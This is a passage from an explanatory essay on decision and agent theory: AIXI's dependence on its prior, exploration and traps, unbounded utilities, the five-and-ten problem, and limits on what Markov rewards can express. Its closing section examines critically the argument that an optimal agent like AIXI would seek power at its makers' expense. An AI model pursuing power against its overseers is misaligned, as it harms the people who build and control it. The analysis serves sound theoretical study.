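The result also affects a measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, which is an agent's average reward across all computable environments, weighted by the same kind of prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior, but AIXI with a suitably dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses a different prior. For some choices of the measure's prior, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

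One can defend AIXI by saying that nobody would choose such priors. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, and they allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard. But it is hard to state what makes a prior natural. One proposal is to require short compilers, programs that translate between the chosen machine and a reference machine. But with ε = 0.01, seven extra bits are enough to run the reference machine's programs on the dogmatic one. A short program can also translate the other way if π is simple, as "do nothing" is. The proposal also still requires someone to choose the reference machine.

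### What exploration can repair

AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but not of actions it never takes, so extra exploration can reduce the influence of a bad prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores enough that its average shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines its prior.

This achievement is weaker than it sounds, because the agent can manage it even if it walks into a trap, a part of the environment that it cannot leave and where rewards are low. The best possible value there is low too, so the shortfall is small. BayesExp also has to try actions that it expects to lose it a great deal of reward. Leike and Hutter's review of the proposed standards does not identify an obvious best one.

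| Standard | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Best in the true environment | The designer must know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimal in all computable environments | Every policy qualifies |
| Best on average under a simplicity prior | The answer depends on the universal machine |
| Shortfall tends to zero in every computable environment | No policy achieves it |
| Average shortfall tends to zero in every computable environment | BayesExp achieves it and AIXI does not, but it permits traps and requires dangerous exploration |

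A narrower class can remove the conflict between learning and safety. In a Markov decision process where the agent can always return to any state, mistakes are reversible. If the agent also looks increasingly far ahead, the policy that is best under its prior approaches the optimal value.

### Utilities without a bound

AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considers an agent whose utility function has no upper bound. He assumes that the agent's utility depends on what it perceives, and that for any given number, a program can find perceptions guaranteed to have a higher utility. The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and these probabilities have a computable lower bound.

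Under these assumptions, every policy has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined:

1. List all computer programs, and let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs outputs. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, because the list includes programs for computing any such function.
2. For each j, there is an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far and then delivers perceptions worth at least B(j), whatever the agent does. Its description is short, since it consists of one of the first j programs and some fixed instructions.
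3. A computable function of j puts a limit on how improbable this environment can be. By line 1, B(j) is infinitely often larger than one divided by the environment's probability.
4. In each of those cases, probability times utility is at least 1. Infinitely many terms of at least 1 cannot have a finite sum.

If utility is unbounded below as well, expected utility is undefined for every policy. This resembles Christiano's worry about choosing breakfast when someone might later offer a St Petersburg gamble. In de Blanc's proof, the simplicity prior already contains the gamble, so nobody has to offer it.

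An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), proved that under such distributions a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded. De Blanc considers a bound the simplest remedy. Removing some computable environments from the class could also work, as could making utility depend on the world itself instead of the agent's perceptions of it. He compares a perception-based utility function to a person who cares about his perception of his family but not about the family itself. An uncomputable utility function can be unbounded and still have convergent expected utilities. For example, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that prints it, every policy has a finite expected utility.

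Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories, and prove that an optimal policy still exists. Continuity means that two histories have similar utilities if they agree for long enough. With finitely many actions and percepts, the set of infinite histories is compact, so a continuous utility function on it is bounded and de Blanc's problem does not arise. The result does not cover the agent that could always wait one more step, because that agent's utility function is discontinuous.

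Wyeth and Hutter's more general agent raises the question of how to interpret those of AIXI's hypotheses that make no predictions beyond a certain point. The usual interpretation is that the agent may die at that point. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing predictions as ignorance about what comes next, and evaluating that ignorance by the worst continuation.

The two interpretations can rank policies differently. In one of their examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes action 2, the interaction has a 50% chance of ending before the reward arrives. A reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2.

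| Interpretation of an ending | Always take action 1 | Always take action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with later rewards of at least 1 | 1 | 4/3 |

In the second row, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at each step, and action 2 adds another 1 at every step the interaction reaches. Someone who knows the environment's probabilities still has to decide what it means for the interaction to end before saying which policy is better.

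### The five-and-ten problem

AIXI is outside its environment. It sends in actions and receives percepts, and it never has to consider itself as part of the world. A real machine is part of its environment and may be able to work out facts about its own behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how this can make even a trivial choice go wrong.

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the rules of the problem. The program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". The agent takes the $5 if the program finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and takes the $10 if the search ends without one.

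Given a long enough search, the agent takes the $5, even though taking the $10 pays more. Let P be the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent will find the proof, see that 5 is larger than 0, and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, and it is false that the agent takes the $10.
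4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this too, by going through lines 1 to 3.
5. Löb's theorem states that if one can prove that a statement's provability would make it true, one can prove the statement. Therefore P is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P turns out to be true. The mistake is using P to evaluate taking the $10. In line 3, the second half of P is true only because the agent does not take the $10, so it would still be true with any other amount in place of $0.

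Using probabilities does not help the agent. To calculate the expected utility given that it takes the $10, it must divide by the probability that it takes the $10. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the result is 0/0. One of the options therefore has no definite value, even though the choice set is complete and the preference for more money is clear.

Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. One is that the agent could look for the shortest proofs first and choose its action based on the first ones it finds. In the simple problem, it quickly proves that the $10 bill is worth $10. But if the environment's program is harder to analyse, a misleading proof can be shorter, so the agent finds it first.

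Adding uncertainty may not help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. A small chance of acting differently can also lead the agent to misjudge the alternative. Suppose a robot always goes left, and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then associates going right with being broken, so it keeps going left.

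A more promising repair is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random. If it plays 1,000 similar rounds and explores in 1% of them, it will take the $10 about ten times and see that it pays $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others.

Exploration can mislead an agent, because an unexpected act can have different consequences from a regular one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can judge character perfectly. The interviewer would never hire someone who steals as a matter of policy, but could not foresee an occasional random theft, which may therefore go unpunished. An agent that learned about stealing only from random thefts would overestimate the value of stealing as a policy.

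People have no trouble taking the $10, and the problem is easy to solve from the outside. We compare an agent that takes the $5 with one that takes the $10 and see that the second gets more. But this comparison already separates the agent from the rest of the world and treats the money as a function of what the agent does. An agent inside the world has to find such a function for itself, and Demski and Garrabrant do not claim to know how it can do so.

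### Ranking policies before or after the evidence

Which policy is optimal can also depend on when the agent evaluates its policies. In a game from the same paper, Alice receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at working out how Alice thinks, then announces his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
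|---|---|---|---|
| Show only a low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show the card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Under the first policy, Bob can infer a high card whenever Alice shows nothing, so the second policy is better before the deal. Once Alice holds a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents. "The optimal player would show a low card" is therefore true if we rank actions after the deal, but false if we rank whole policies before it.

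Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that Alice would have chosen before the deal. This requires her earlier self to foresee every situation she might face, which is hard for an agent that is smaller than its world and keeps discovering new possibilities.

### What a reward can express

So far the agent has had a reward or utility function to maximize. A designer has to write one that ranks policies the way she wants. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward.

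In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) test this claim for Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, and prove that some tasks have no such reward. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its designer wants it to press one button of each colour and does not mind which colour it presses in which room. Let V(red, blue) be the value of always pressing red in the first room and blue in the second.

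1. The rewards in the two rooms add up, so V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue). Each side contains each button in each room once.
2. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right.
3. The two sides are equal, so no Markov reward makes exactly the two acceptable policies better than the others.

For a similar reason, it is impossible to express the task "always move in the same direction" for a robot on a grid. Moving north in one square is acceptable only if the robot also moves north in all the others.

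Some tasks become expressible if the designer accepts near-optimal policies. Suppose she objects only to pressing blue in both rooms. With a reward of 1 for each red press, the three acceptable policies earn 2, 1 and 1 per round, and the bad one earns 0. But no reward can make all three exactly optimal, because by the equation in line 1, the bad one would then be optimal too.

For any finite environment, Abel and colleagues give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. When they applied it to random tasks in small environments, almost every setting included some tasks with no suitable reward. The share of such tasks was larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know where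 her robot will operate.

These limits are compatible with the earlier result that some utility function fits any behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise notes that one can build a time-varying reward for any expert's policy, so finding one means little. Fitting a reward to a single policy is easy, but a designer who wants to accept several policies and reject the rest needs one reward that satisfies many comparisons.

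Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state exactly when preferences over finite histories reduce to a Markov reward. The preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, which the paper calls temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the history A with an extra step t at the start. The fifth axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)],

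where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. Adding the same first step to two histories may shrink the difference between them, but may not reverse it. When all five axioms hold, there is a reward r such that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

The preferences of the button-pressing robot's designer violate the fifth axiom. If the robot presses red in the first room, she prefers that it press blue in the second, and if it presses blue first, she prefers red. The first preference requires u(blue) > u(red) and the second requires the opposite. Including the last button pressed in the robot's state removes the conflict, because she can then give a reward of 1 whenever the robot presses a different colour from the last one. This change is harmless because the designer, like the mango-lover, can say in advance what she cares about, but it gives the robot a larger problem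 to learn.

The theorem gives conditions under which a reward can represent preferences, but it doesn't establish that any policy is best. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy above another if the first is at least as good from some point on, much like the overtaking criterion. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that the preference between two policies may switch back and forth for a long time before it settles.

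### Goals that break the axioms

Limits on expected harm can make preferences violate the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi firm wants to maximize expected earnings while keeping its expected safety margin at or above zero. Plan X earns 10 with a margin of −1, plan Y earns 5 with a margin of 0, and plan Z earns nothing with a margin of 1.

| Plan | Expected earnings | Expected safety margin | Permitted? |
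|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −1 | No |
| Y | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Even chance of X or Z | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Even chance of Y or Z | 2.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

The firm prefers Y to X, but prefers the mixture containing X to the one containing Y, so no single reward can represent its goal. A critic of the reward hypothesis can take this as a counterexample, and a defender can reply that the firm's goal is irrational by the standard of the axioms, but the mathematics does not determine which of them is right.

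Attitudes to risk cause a different problem. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses either 0 or 1 to add to it. It values a policy at the average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 has a value of 1.5 − 3 · 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first result always gives a total of 1, so the variance is zero and the value is 1. The agent must remember the first result to do this, so a reward that depends only on the latest step will not produce this policy. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom and suggest letting the reward depend on the earlier result as well. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

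Designers can also replace the single-number reward with a list of numbers compared lexicographically. A taxi might minimize its chance of a collision and use earnings only to break ties. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) obtain such rewards by dropping the continuity axiom. They show that optimal policies for these rewards keep many of the convenient properties they have with ordinary rewards, whereas optimal policies under constraints like the taxi firm's do not.

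If several people supply the preferences, their combined preferences may not form a ranking that a reward could represent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) considers three responses, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in two thirds of comparisons. These preferences form a loop like the traveller's, which can happen even if each rater is consistent. In the usual model, the difference between two rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to the other. Each difference would therefore have to be ln 2, or about 0.69, and the three would total about 2.08 around the loop, but the differences between any three numbers taken around a loop add up to 0. No reward can fit these preferences, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not change that.

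### Agents that never finish learning

Even when the reward is suitable and an optimum exists, that optimum may not be a useful standard for an agent that never stops learning. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that four foundations of reinforcement learning are unsuited to such agents: Markov decision processes, the focus on optimal policies, the expected sum of rewards, and test environments that restart after each episode. They propose replacing all four together, because each supports the others.

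The robot at the two doors shows why an optimal policy can be a poor standard for a learner. Suppose the robot can never come back after going through a door. In environment R the optimal policy goes right, but a robot with no information cannot know this. If it goes left, comparing it with the optimal policy measures its bad luck. It would be fairer to judge how well the robot used the experience it had. Bowling and Elelimy draw on hindsight rationality, a standard based on whether an agent would, in hindsight, have done better by changing its behaviour in specified ways. This standard also needs a definite list of the changes to consider.

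### Questions for a claim about an optimal agent

Wyeth and Hutter mention an argument that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards its makers gave it, even at their expense. The results in this section suggest questions to ask before accepting such a claim.

| Question | Applied to the claim about power |
|---|---|
| Which policies may the agent follow? | AIXI's policy is not computable, so a claim about a machine needs a further argument that the machine behaves similarly |
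| Which environments count, and with what weights? | With a dogmatic prior for "do nothing", AIXI does nothing for as long as it expects a modest reward from doing so |
| Does an optimal policy exist? | Yes, with bounded rewards and discounting, but not if waiting to act is always better |
| What does the standard exclude? | If "optimal" means Pareto optimal, seeking power is optimal and so is avoiding it |
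| Do all optimal policies behave as claimed? | With an indifference prior, some seek power and others do not |
| When does the agent evaluate its policies? | A policy that was best at the start may require an action that looks worse later |
| Can the agent reason about its own actions? | If so, the claim must explain how it values the actions it will not take |
| Does the reward represent what its designers want? | If no reward can, the optimal policy for the reward they chose may be one they would reject |

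Someone who thinks AIXI would seek power can answer the second question by restricting the claim to priors that do not single out a policy in advance. The claim then depends on whether power increases expected reward across the environments that are likely under those priors, and the definition of an optimal agent does not determine whether it does.
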